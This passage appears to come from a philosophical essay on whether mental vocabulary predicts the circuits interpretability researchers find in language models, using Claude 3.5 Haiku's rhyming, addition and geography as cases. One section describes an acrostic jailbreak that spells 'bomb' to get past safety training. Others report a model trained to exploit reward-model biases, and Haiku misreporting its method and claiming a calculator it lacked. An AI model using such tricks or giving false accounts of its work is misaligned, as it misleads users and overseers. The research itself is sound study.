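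Models fail more often on longer chains. In the data from Liu and colleagues, among questions for which it knew every fact, Llama 3 8B failed 41% of those with two steps and 59% of those with three or four. The failure rate also depends on the choice of questions and the age of the model, as Sonnet 4.5's nearly perfect score on its 50 questions shows.

Writing out the steps helps. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's test, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in text before answering, failed 18% of the combined questions, while GPT-4o, which answers immediately, failed 49%. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a model can use "John Lennon" more easily when the name is in the text than when it exists only as an internal state.

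These experiments use real facts, so a model may get a question right because it has seen the answer before, and it is hard to search all of its training data to check. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked for the city where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 other couples, the training also included the two-step question and its answer, so the models had many examples of the task.

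The models learned the individual facts, and they could usually answer the combined question if they wrote out the middle step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then varied how Llama 3 8B had learned the facts:

| Where the two facts came from | Combined question, answered immediately |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts, learned from separate documents | No better than chance |
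| Two invented facts, learned from the same document | Some correct answers |
| Two invented facts, both given in the prompt | Some correct answers |
| An invented fact about a person and a real fact from the original training | About 20% correct |

The successes with a shared document are weak evidence of inference. When "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same document, the model can learn a direct link between them, like the shortcut Haiku has between Dallas and Austin.

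Mixing invented and real facts is a better test, because no document could have connected the two. After learning that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama sometimes correctly named Scala's creator when asked who had created her favourite language. This is good evidence that a model can combine facts it learned separately without writing out the intermediate step. But Llama recalled almost all the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had combined them whenever it could recall both, it should have scored close to 65%, but it scored less than a third of that.

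Biran and colleagues' explanation, that the middle step comes too late, doesn't account for the complete failure with invented facts. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be stored in a usable order. Balesni and colleagues forced the usable order by training marriages into the lower layers and birthplaces into higher ones, and the model still failed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest a different reason. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial facts, some of which also appeared in two-step examples during training. The models learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if the second fact had been the second step in a training example. The first fact didn't need to have appeared in any two-step example.

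Suppose, in the Dallas example, that a model has seen "the capital of Texas is Austin" only as a separate statement. When it reads that statement, the lower layers find Austin, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. When the question mentions Dallas instead, the lower layers are used to find Texas, so the upper layers would have to find Austin, which they never learned to do. Zhang and colleagues supported this account by training the upper layers to work from internal representations of the facts, which greatly improved the results. A model that reused the same layers for a second pass could also answer the kinds of question that the other models failed.

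This would fit the results from Balesni and colleagues. Their invented birthplaces had never been the second step in a combination, but a real fact about Scala may well have been during the original training. Nobody has confirmed that large models fail for the same reason as these eight-layer models.

Models can fail a two-step question even when both facts are in the prompt and don't have to be retrieved from memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences that give three people's birth years, say which other people were born in the same years, and ask for the birth year of one of those others. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, got about half right, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

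We can fit all of these failures into a mental description by adding, after the fact, that the model knew both facts but didn't connect them, as also happens with people. But this addition gives no reason to expect a failure with Russ and Hay and an occasional success with Nadia and Scala. The account from Zhang and colleagues does make such predictions, because it depends on how the model has previously used the second fact.

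A model may also have the same piece of knowledge in more than one form. In the July 2026 study, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

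## Did the mental description come first, and how often did it mislead?

A match between a mental description and a circuit counts for more if the description came first, as it did for two-step questions. Lindsey and colleagues started from the intuition that the Dallas question takes two steps, and other groups had already searched for an unstated middle step. The history of the rhyme result is less clear-cut.

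### What the Haiku team expected

The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed that it improvised its rhymes, but they found that it planned them. According to Anthropic, they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". The technical paper connects this guess with training, since one might think a model that learns to predict one word at a time would improvise. This is reasoning from the design stance, and it led to the wrong prediction about the circuit.

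The team's expectation may have been weaker than "set out to show" suggests. After the announcement, one reader wrote online that the expectation was shocking, because models had long rhymed better than seemed possible without planning. A team member replied that they had not doubted that models plan in general, but that they had several hypotheses about poetry, and planning did not stand out as the best one until they saw the evidence.

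Expecting improvisation protected the team from the bias of researchers who hope to find a plan and may read one into an ambiguous feature. The team was looking for two paths that met at the last word. This doesn't show that the mental description predicted the circuit, because the mistaken guess was also a mental description. Anthropic had expected the model to "make sure to pick a word that rhymes" at the end. The model has the same goal in the planning and improvisation accounts, which differ only in when it acts on that goal.

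### Earlier guesses about planning

People had been arguing about this for at least two years. A blog post from February 2023, *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, called that idea misleading at best. Developers train the model by having it predict words. Training produces a complex structure of weights, and nobody then understood how that structure generated text.

When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word*, a reader replied that the model keeps nothing except the text so far, whereas a jazz musician also has thoughts that aren't in the notes already played. Any plan the model makes at "Once upon a" therefore has to be rebuilt from scratch at "Once upon a time", and could be very different.

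The model's state at the newline depends only on the text up to that point, so recomputing it gives the same result, and later words can't change it. The reply is right that the text determines everything the model can use, but this doesn't make an earlier plan unstable.

Nor does next-word training rule out planning. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

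*P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*w*<sub>*n*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

A model that got every factor right would therefore write whole couplets with the same frequencies as people do, including couplets that people had planned. The ending of a line even enters into the probability of a word in the middle. Given the text as far as "His hunger was",

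*P*(like) = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *P*(line ends in *e*) × *P*(like | line ends in *e*)

where the sum runs over all possible endings *e*. But the formula only gives the right probability, and a model could arrive at it in different ways. It could represent "rabbit" and work backwards, or it could have learned directly that comparisons are common in lines like this one.

*Anticipation in LLMs*, a forum post that was online by April 2024, develops the second possibility with a poem that GPT-3 wrote about an angry turtle. The last two lines end in "true" and "he'll be friends with you". The word "with" seems to set up "you", because most other rhymes for "true" would sound odd after it. But in poems, a line that follows one ending in "true" often ends in "you", so it also tends to contain words that lead up to "you". GPT-3 could have learned to use those words through correlation, perhaps even if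 its training data had lacked the second word of every rhyming pair.

Of the early discussions, this post comes closest to using the intentional stance. It starts with good human poets, who have to anticipate the coming rhyme, and at first considers it plausible that a model picks its rhymes in pairs. It then concludes otherwise, because in poems by GPT-3 and GPT-4 the second word of a pair usually fitted worse than the first. For example, "shell" suits a poem about a turtle, but its partner "tell" turns the poem away from the turtle's anger.

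GPT-4 failed at other tasks that seem to need foresight. In one, it had to turn 4 into 50 by choosing the order in which to square, add 2 and multiply by 3. Squaring, then tripling, then adding 2 works. GPT-4 chose an order that gives 196, although it could calculate that value correctly when asked. The author concluded that there was no clear evidence of anticipation.

In hindsight, the poems tested for a more ambitious plan than the one found in Haiku. The author was looking for a model that chooses both rhyming words before writing either, whereas Haiku was given the first line and had to find only the second rhyming word. A model that finishes one line and then plans the next would produce what the author saw, a natural first word followed by a more strained second one.

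The post thanks Adam Jermyn for his comments. Jermyn later co-authored the Haiku study and posted the announcement on LessWrong on 27 March 2025. So at least one member of the team had probably seen a detailed case for improvisation.

Bubeck and colleagues (2023) were also sceptical, and listed a lack of planning in text generation among GPT-4's limitations in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They also reported a mathematical proof that GPT-4 began with a creative and far from obvious step, which might suggest that it had planned ahead. But GPT-4 was not especially good at such proofs, and *Anticipation in LLMs* says this one might have been luck.

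There were expectations on the other side too. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* concluded in April 2024 that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot. The paper based this conclusion on training experiments and used the comparison with human speakers only to raise the question.

The closest thing to a successful prediction comes from online discussions after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. One participant argued that ChatGPT rhymed too well to be ending one line on any plausible word and then finding a rhyme only at the end of the next. The participant concluded that it was almost surely planning somewhere and suggested rhyme as a test case for interpretability research. Another thought that the model already looked ahead, and that training on human feedback had probably just made it rely on this more.

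These were good guesses, but they were based on how well ChatGPT rhymed, and they left open where or how it planned. The first participant also doubted that ChatGPT understood rhyme, and thought it kept to pairs of words it had memorised. Nobody appears to have predicted from the model's goals, in a dated statement before March 2025, that it would choose a word at the line break and write towards it. That prediction is easy to derive now, but doing so would be a reconstruction after the fact.

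The couplet result did lead to a guess that more clearly counts as a prediction. A participant in the discussion of the announcement expected similar planning in many other places, such as choosing "an" before "astronomer" or writing code. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with "an accountant" support the first example in larger Qwen-3 models. The guess could have been wrong, and it was for the two smallest models. However, the participant was extrapolating from a known circuit as well as from what the task requires.

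Doubts about planning in ordinary text persisted after the rhyme result. In March 2026, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* still favoured the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

### Would a person who wanted to rhyme plan ahead?

Even if someone had made the prediction in time, it would have been fairly imprecise. People think ahead when they speak. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* cites decades of linguistic research in which people anticipated language words ahead, and sometimes whole sentences ahead. Maar and colleagues cite studies in which speakers used various strategies to plan their words. These findings make it reasonable to expect planning from a system that writes like a person. But they don't show how far ahead a speaker plans in a particular sentence, and conversation makes different demands from verse.

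Someone improvising verse might begin a line and trust that they will find a rhyme by the end. That is sensible when there are many rhymes, as for "night", and riskier when there are few, as for "grab it". So how early we should expect a rational writer to choose a rhyme depends on how many are available. A prediction that the model chooses earlier when rhymes are scarce would be more specific than a prediction that it plans, but none of the early discussions made it.

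A language model also works under different conditions from a human poet. It can't take back a word it has written, as a poet can by crossing out a line that leads nowhere, so planning ahead is more useful to it. But a poet can think for as long as necessary before starting the line, while a model does a fixed amount of processing for each token.

Some sceptics have argued that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this argument applies naturally to planning inside the model, but they answer that rhyme needs only limited, heuristic planning. They point out that earlier programs wrote verse with relatively simple tools. This is a fair answer to the sceptics, but it also weakens the prediction, because if simple tools are enough to write rhyming verse, a system doesn't need to choose the rhyming word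 early.

Saying that a model wants to rhyme also doesn't specify whether it stores a word or a sound, how many candidates it considers, or where it keeps them. Haiku has "rabbit" at the newline, Gemma-2-9B may have only a sound there, and a Qwen model turns to the rhyme halfway through the line, but all three could be described as wanting to rhyme. The description of the Dallas question was more specific. It predicted only Sacramento as the answer when the researchers replaced Texas with California, and any other city would have counted against the description.

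### Adding 36 and 59

In several other parts of the Haiku study, an ordinary mental description would have led us to expect the wrong mechanism. For example, Haiku correctly gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. If we say that it knows how to add, we would probably expect it to use one of the two methods Anthropic considered, either recalling a memorized sum or adding the digits from right to left and carrying the 1, as children learn in school.

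Lindsey and colleagues recorded how individual features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the result. Its features represent adding something near 57, then adding something near 36 to something near 60, and finally a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

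Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, because the next numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are both further from 92. An estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is always enough to identify the sum, and the model never has to carry a digit.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers computed the graph for this conversation as well, tracing back from the "95" that Haiku had given. They found the same features as before, so the different wording had not made Haiku switch to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them.

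The mental description fails twice here, because both "it knows how to add" and the model's own account suggest the wrong method. We would normally accept such an account from a person who seemed sincere. Afterwards, we can easily give a better description by saying that Haiku estimates the total and works out the last digit separately, as people sometimes do. But wanting the right answer doesn't favour this method over carrying.

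In another example, one of the features for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to supply the year (1995) of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. We might say that the model remembers when the article came out, or perhaps that it is guessing.

According to the graph, the model uses addition to predict the year of volume 36. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Features for the journal's founding date combine with the same features that the model uses for ordinary sums. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that addition contributes to the date.

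### Familiar names and invented facts

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The natural description is that it searched its memory, found nothing and said so, which would make the failed search the cause of the refusal.

In the circuit, refusal instead seems to be the default. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that receive input from features for the chat format, so they seem to be active whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names also seem to become active by default when a name appears, and they strengthen the refusal. When the name is familiar, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress both groups and the model answers. Haiku refuses to answer about Batkin because nothing suppresses the refusal.

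The default is a trait of the assistant that Anthropic trained the model to play. Without the chat format, Haiku continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

Interventions support most of this circuit. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features for the Jordan question, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers think this suggests they have found only part of the mechanism.

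The search account and the circuit both predict an answer about Jordan and a refusal about Batkin. Their predictions differ when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the Haiku study.

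In the graph, Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these held back the refusal even though Haiku did not know the answer. Once it began to answer, it made a plausible guess. When the researchers strongly suppressed the same features, Haiku eventually refused. "It assumed it would know, because the name was familiar" is a good mental description of this circuit, but hardly the first to come to mind. An observer might instead say that Haiku believed Karpathy had written the paper, or that it was lying, though the graph suggests otherwise. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the model has any deeper awareness of what it knows.

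### A calculation that left no trace

In a version of the cosine problem without a suggested answer, Haiku gave a result and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. If a person made this claim, we would take it as either true or a lie.

Lindsey and colleagues found no sign in the attribution graph that the model calculated the cosine, and they think it was just guessing. They call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making something up without caring whether it is true. This mental description fits the graph better than "it calculated the cosine" or "it lied". Calling it a lie would require some sign that the model represented its claim as false.

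The graphs miss much of what the model does, so finding no calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. The result is more credible here because the same method did detect a calculation in the square root problem. Even if Haiku guessed, its guess may not have been random. The researchers point out that it could have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a randomly chosen angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0.

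### Understanding a word and acting on a goal

The mental description misled most strikingly on a prompt designed to get around Haiku's safety training. The user asked Haiku to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and to explain how to make one. Haiku wrote "BOMB", started to answer, and refused a sentence later. Since it had worked out the word, we would suppose that it understood the request and was briefly willing to help.

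In the graph, however, Haiku extracts the letters through separate operations and never combines them into a representation of a bomb. It writes the word without representing its meaning, so nothing activates the features for harmful requests at that point. Its spelling errors fit this account. It had about a 10% probability of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH", which would be odd if it had represented the whole word.

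The same study also covers a model whose goal was known before anyone traced its circuits. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which are auxiliary models that score answers during training. If the model acts on this goal, features that represent these biases should contribute to its odd habits, such as following a requested poem with a second poem about the task.

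The prediction was right for the poems. The features were active, and suppressing them reduced the probability of a second poem from about 48% to 12%. The model was never directly trained to add such poems, so a general goal is a more plausible explanation than a learned habit.

One of the supposed biases was a liking for chocolate in recipes, and the model had been trained on it directly. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed, but stronger paths came from features for recipes in general, so the answer seems to come more from habit than from the goal. The goal still mattered, since steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A description that mentioned only the goal would have predicted the answer correctly but missed its main cause.

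### Why the cases don't give a success rate

We can't tell from the published cases how often mental descriptions point to the right mechanism, because those cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying graphs. Suppose mental descriptions fitted half of the prompts in that quarter. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 12.5%, if they fitted none of the other prompts, to 87.5%, if they fitted all of them.

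Selection could bias the count of hits and misses in either direction. Researchers like surprising results, so misses such as the addition circuit may be more likely to be published. But their tools are better at finding mechanisms made of parts that people can name. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is easy to read because each step corresponds to a familiar concept, and even the addition circuit consists of steps that make sense to us, such as estimating a total. A mechanism with no counterpart in ordinary language would probably end up in the part of the graph that nobody can interpret, so it wouldn't be counted as either a hit or a miss.

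It's also unclear how many guesses the researchers made, or how many were right, because they did not formally register their hypotheses in advance or compare them blind with the results. Their "subjective answer" is that they did find mechanisms they would not have guessed. For the cosine problems, though, they acknowledge having had a clear guess about what they might find.

How often the mental description misled also depends on what counts as one case. Rhyme planning could be one hit, or each poem could be scored separately, and the team found planned words in only about half of the poems. The addition example could be one miss or two, depending on whether Haiku's false explanation counts separately from its unexpected method.

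The score also depends on which description we choose. "Haiku can tell that it doesn't know Batkin" roughly fits the circuit, but "Haiku searched its memory and found nothing" does not. Both would have seemed natural before the experiment, so anyone scoring the case afterwards can pick either.

Even a fixed description is sometimes hard to score. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the case of a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. It chose chest pain, which would help a doctor decide between heart failure and a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. In the graph, features for both conditions contributed to the answer. But the researchers could not tell whether Haiku chose chest pain because it would separate the two diagnoses or because it goes with heart trouble in general.

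## Does a matching circuit vindicate the mental vocabulary?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its circuit identifies Texas and then Austin, as a person who knows some geography would. Two philosophers could accept this and still disagree about whether Haiku knows that Dallas is in Texas, because they disagree about what knowing, believing and intending require. If they require only the right behaviour, the circuit is irrelevant, whereas if these words refer to inner states of a particular kind, circuits are some of the best evidence we could have.

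### When behaviour is enough

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that a system has a belief if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour and the belief is part of the most predictive interpretation. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. On Dennett's version, we can credit a system with beliefs before we find any representations inside it. We look for inner states that we can interpret as representations only after we find that the stance works.

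Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, not just interpretations by an observer. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item, even if the description has some errors. Suppose a page of black and white dots forms stripes, but one dot in ten has the wrong colour. Describing the stripes and listing the exceptions is still shorter than listing every dot, so the stripes are real.

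By this standard, whether a model wants its lines to rhyme depends on how well that description predicts the lines, regardless of how the model produces them. In Jacopin's experiment, Gemma-2-2B rhymed only 28% of its unpatched lines, which is a weak pattern. The description fits Qwen3-14B better, since it produced perfect rhymes for about 60% of its openings, although it hardly prepares for them.

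Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They begin with the opposing view that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs or aims. On that view, any meaning in its output would have to come from text that people wrote.

They defend this view for much of what models write, including new sentences. A simple program that swaps names might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but its meaning still comes from human text because its words and grammar do. The view is harder to defend when a model makes up a name for something new. No earlier text used the name for that thing, so the model can't have borrowed the reference.

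Lederman and Mahowald argue that we can explain such cases more simply if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists hold that a system has these states if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. The invented names are therefore evidence that language models have these states, at least for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence.

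This argument uses no evidence from inside the model. If it is right, nobody needed a circuit to show that Haiku has intentions. Circuits could still help an interpretationist choose between descriptions that fit the behaviour seen so far, by suggesting new questions to ask, such as the one about Karpathy's papers.

Interpretationists also have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, because a belief predicts an action only when combined with a desire. So Haiku's working in the cosine problem fits both trust in the user and a wish to agree. In the square root version, Haiku ended with the correct answer whatever the user suggested, which counts against a simple desire to agree.

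The view is harder to apply when a model's behaviour is inconsistent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in wording leads a model to act very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as ways of pursuing one goal. For example, Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport when a user asked, but wrote "Pickleball" when it had to complete a sentence.

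Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie all the outputs. The first reply implies very short-lived agents, one of which admits that it doesn't know about Batkin while another writes that he plays pickleball. The second is more attractive, but "pleasing the user" is so flexible that we could fit it to almost any answer afterwards, much as we could attribute a desire to the lectern.

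### The machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't make a machine intelligent. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) explains his argument and applies it to language models. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of sensible ways. Block imagines a machine in which programmers have stored all of them. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could discuss any topic as well as an intelligent person, but it only looks things up, so Block concludes that it isn't intelligent.

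We can imagine a similar machine for couplets, with a table that contains a good second line for every first line. The description "it wants the lines to rhyme" would predict every ending, so someone who judges by behaviour alone seems forced to say that the table wants to rhyme.

If the question is what intelligence consists in, the argument only requires that the machine be logically possible, and it is. This holds even if, as one objection goes, nobody could build such a table. With only 100 sensible choices for each word, there would be 100<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, possible forty-word conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Grzankowski accepts that this number is shockingly large.

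Real models are too small to contain the whole table, but any of them may contain pieces of it, such as a stored answer to the question about Dallas. Whether a model looked up a particular answer is therefore an empirical question, and the model's behaviour may not settle it.

Grzankowski makes this point against Bubeck and colleagues, who judged GPT-4's intelligence from its answers to difficult prompts. When a child or a crow passes a psychological test, we know from biology that its brain resembles ours in relevant ways, which helps us rule out mere mimicry of intelligence. We have no such knowledge about a language model, so Grzankowski recommends looking inside it.

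The interventions on the Dallas question do much of what he asks for. A lookup table would pair the question with "Austin" and have nothing in between for researchers to change. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so it at least looked up or worked out the capital in a separate step. That step may be a lookup from a state to its capital, but this hardly counts against the model, since people also recall capitals instead of deriving them. Block's machine seems unintelligent because it never combines what it has stored.

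A system can also be flexible without being sensitive to meaning. Grzankowski takes an example from Bender and Koller (2020), in which a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and begins to answer them. Its answers don't follow a script, but they also don't depend on what the messages mean.

Grzankowski turns to the philosopher Fred Dretske to say what more is needed. Suppose an animal has a brain state that tends to occur when there is fruit overhead and comes to make the animal reach up. The animal gets to eat, so learning preserves the link. On Dretske's account, the state now represents fruit, because the animal uses it for what it indicates. A thermostat also has a part that indicates the temperature and switches on the heating, but only because an engineer arranged it that way. Grzankowski thinks language models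 may be more like the animal, since training forms their internal links and nobody designs each one.

The "Texas" features fit this account fairly well. They are active when a text is about Texas, and training presumably kept their link to "Austin" because it improved predictions. But training rewarded correct predictions about text, so the features may represent only that certain words are likely to appear. In another paper, described on PhilPeople, the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that text-only models may represent the real world, but that showing this requires carefully ruling out deflationary readings like this one.

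The "rabbit" features at the newline fit less well. They help bring about a word the model has yet to write, rather than indicating a rabbit in the first line, which has none. Ward (2026) proposes a different account for states that direct what a system does. On this account, calling such a state a representation is worthwhile if it helps explain how the system reaches a particular outcome when conditions vary. Haiku's rewritten lines are some evidence that the label helps here, because the model reached the same injected word by a different route in each poem.

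### Inner states that reason

Jerry Fodor was a realist about beliefs in a stronger sense than Dennett. For Fodor, a belief is an inner state that has content and causes behaviour in ways that follow ordinary patterns of reasoning. If I believe it's raining and want to stay dry, these states should lead me to take an umbrella, and they should do so because of what they represent.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet these conditions on representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never given the board or the rules, but probes could read the state of each square from its internal activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the represented squares, the model's moves changed to suit the new board, so the model was using the representation.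 The probes' accuracy alone would not have shown this, because a probe might have learned the rules itself and worked out the board from a record of the moves.

They treat the Haiku results as a further step because these show representations combining into chains that drive behaviour. The Dallas circuit is a good example, since it goes through the same steps as an ordinary argument would.

Other circuits meet the causal condition but not the reasoning condition. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its inner states cause the right answer, but not through the steps Haiku describes when asked how it got there. A realist can still say that Haiku knows the sum is 95 and deny that it carried the 1. In the "bomb" prompt, the realist has to deny more, because Haiku wrote the word without combining its letters into anything that represented a bomb.

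On this view, it is hard to say how closely a mechanism must resemble ours. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes several versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a larger system. If the role consists only of dispositions to think and behave in certain ways, an artificial system can have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists instead use the findings of human psychology to identify the role, and may deny that a system built very differently from us has beliefs. A strict enough standard would exclude a model because it adds numbers in an unusual way, while a loose one might include a thermostat.

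Goldstein and Levinstein find representations in language models but don't conclude that the models have beliefs and desires. Both also require stable dispositions to act, and the evidence for those seems inconclusive to them. They are impressed by agents that write software over many steps, breaking a goal into parts and changing their approach when a test fails. But users set these agents' goals, and the agents' behaviour may come from competing influences instead of a coherent set of desires. We can learn little about whether a model has coherent desires from how it completes one line of verse.

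### Separate, meaningful and causally active

Ramsey, Stich and Garon set out a more specific test in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that when we explain an action by a belief, we assume that beliefs are separate from one another, have meaning, and cause what people do. They then described a small neural network that had learned to judge statements such as "dogs have fur" as true or false. It stored everything it had learned across the same connections, so no part of it was the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them, a position called eliminativism.

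The "Texas" features do well on separateness, because Lindsey and colleagues could replace them while leaving the request for a capital in place. Part of this separation may come from the transcoder, since its training favours a small number of active features. The swap worked in Haiku itself, so the separation isn't only in the transcoder, though many such swaps failed in newer models.

These features are active only while the model processes the question, whereas a person believes that Dallas is in Texas even when asleep. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated that defenders of belief might point to passing patterns of activity, and replied that a belief is something lasting. In a language model, the lasting part is in the weights that link "Dallas" to "Texas". To show that this link is a separate belief, researchers would have to remove it without disturbing what the model knows about Houston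 or about Dallas's other properties. The Dallas experiments changed the model's passing activity rather than its weights, so they don't show whether the belief is separate.

What the features mean is also less clear than their labels suggest. The "Texas" features look more like a concept than a belief, because a belief can be true or false and "Texas" by itself is neither. The concept could form part of a belief, such as that the state in question is Texas. Similarly, "rabbit" at the newline might mean "this line will end in *rabbit*" or only the idea of a rabbit, as the line about "a timid hare" suggests.

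The causal condition exposes a weakness in the Dallas evidence. Ramsey and colleagues imagine Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office: to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. We normally assume that she could have both reasons but go because of only one. Haiku likewise has two paths to "Austin", and the swap doesn't show which one produced the answer when nobody interfered. The evidence for the "rabbit" features is somewhat stronger, because suppressing them changed the ending.

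Both sets of features pass parts of a test that the 1990 network failed, but neither clearly amounts to a belief. An interpretationist would reject the test anyway, because if beliefs are patterns in behaviour, they needn't correspond to separate internal components. It also isn't obvious that human beliefs would pass the test.

Programs that keep written notes of their goals and plans pass this test more easily. *AI Wellbeing* argues that such language agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, and that their language of thought is English. Each note is a separate sentence with a meaning, and the program reads it before acting. But the note may not explain the action, just as Haiku's account of how it did addition was false.

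### Understanding in degrees

Whether a mental word applies to a model may not always be a yes-or-no question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide understanding into three levels and look for the kind of internal organisation that would support each. At the first, a model forms a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. Haiku's "green" feature, which also responds to misspellings, is a good candidate. At the second, the model connects features in ways that reflect facts about the world, as with Dallas and Texas.

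At the highest level, a model replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit that captures the principle behind them. Haiku's addition circuit arguably belongs at this level. It is more than a list of answers, because Haiku uses it both for ordinary sums and to predict the year of a journal volume.

We can therefore say that Haiku understands addition without claiming that it adds as a person does. Beckmann and Queloz note that models, unlike people, use several different mechanisms in parallel, and both the sum and the Dallas question show this. But it is hard to decide when one of these mechanisms counts as understanding if another may have produced the answer. If Haiku sometimes reaches "Austin" by the shortcut, its understanding of the geography may play no part in those cases.

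### Why a circuit needs behaviour

The same inner state can match more than one mental word. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, compare belief with acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what we accept varies with our practical aims. Both guide action, so we can't tell whether a state is a belief or an acceptance just from the fact that it affects the output.

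Haiku's "Texas" features could therefore be part of a belief about Dallas, or of something Haiku accepts in order to answer the question. Friedman and Duede would tell these apart by changing the evidence and the practical stakes, and watching what the model does across many kinds of conversation. Tracing the circuit for a single prompt, however completely, can't show how the model behaves across those conversations.

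The experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 named a French author but went on writing in Spanish illustrates their concern. The altered state guided one kind of behaviour and not the other, so the choice of author alone does not establish that the model believed the passage was in French. Perhaps the model has beliefs that apply only in certain contexts, as some philosophers think people do, or perhaps "believes" is the wrong word for this state.

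Friedman and Duede support their case with an example from neuroscience. Researchers studying weakly electric fish first applied electrical signals to the whole fish. They then observed how the fish hunted and learned that prey produce much more localised signals. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, the behaviour of language models can suggest which circuits to look for.

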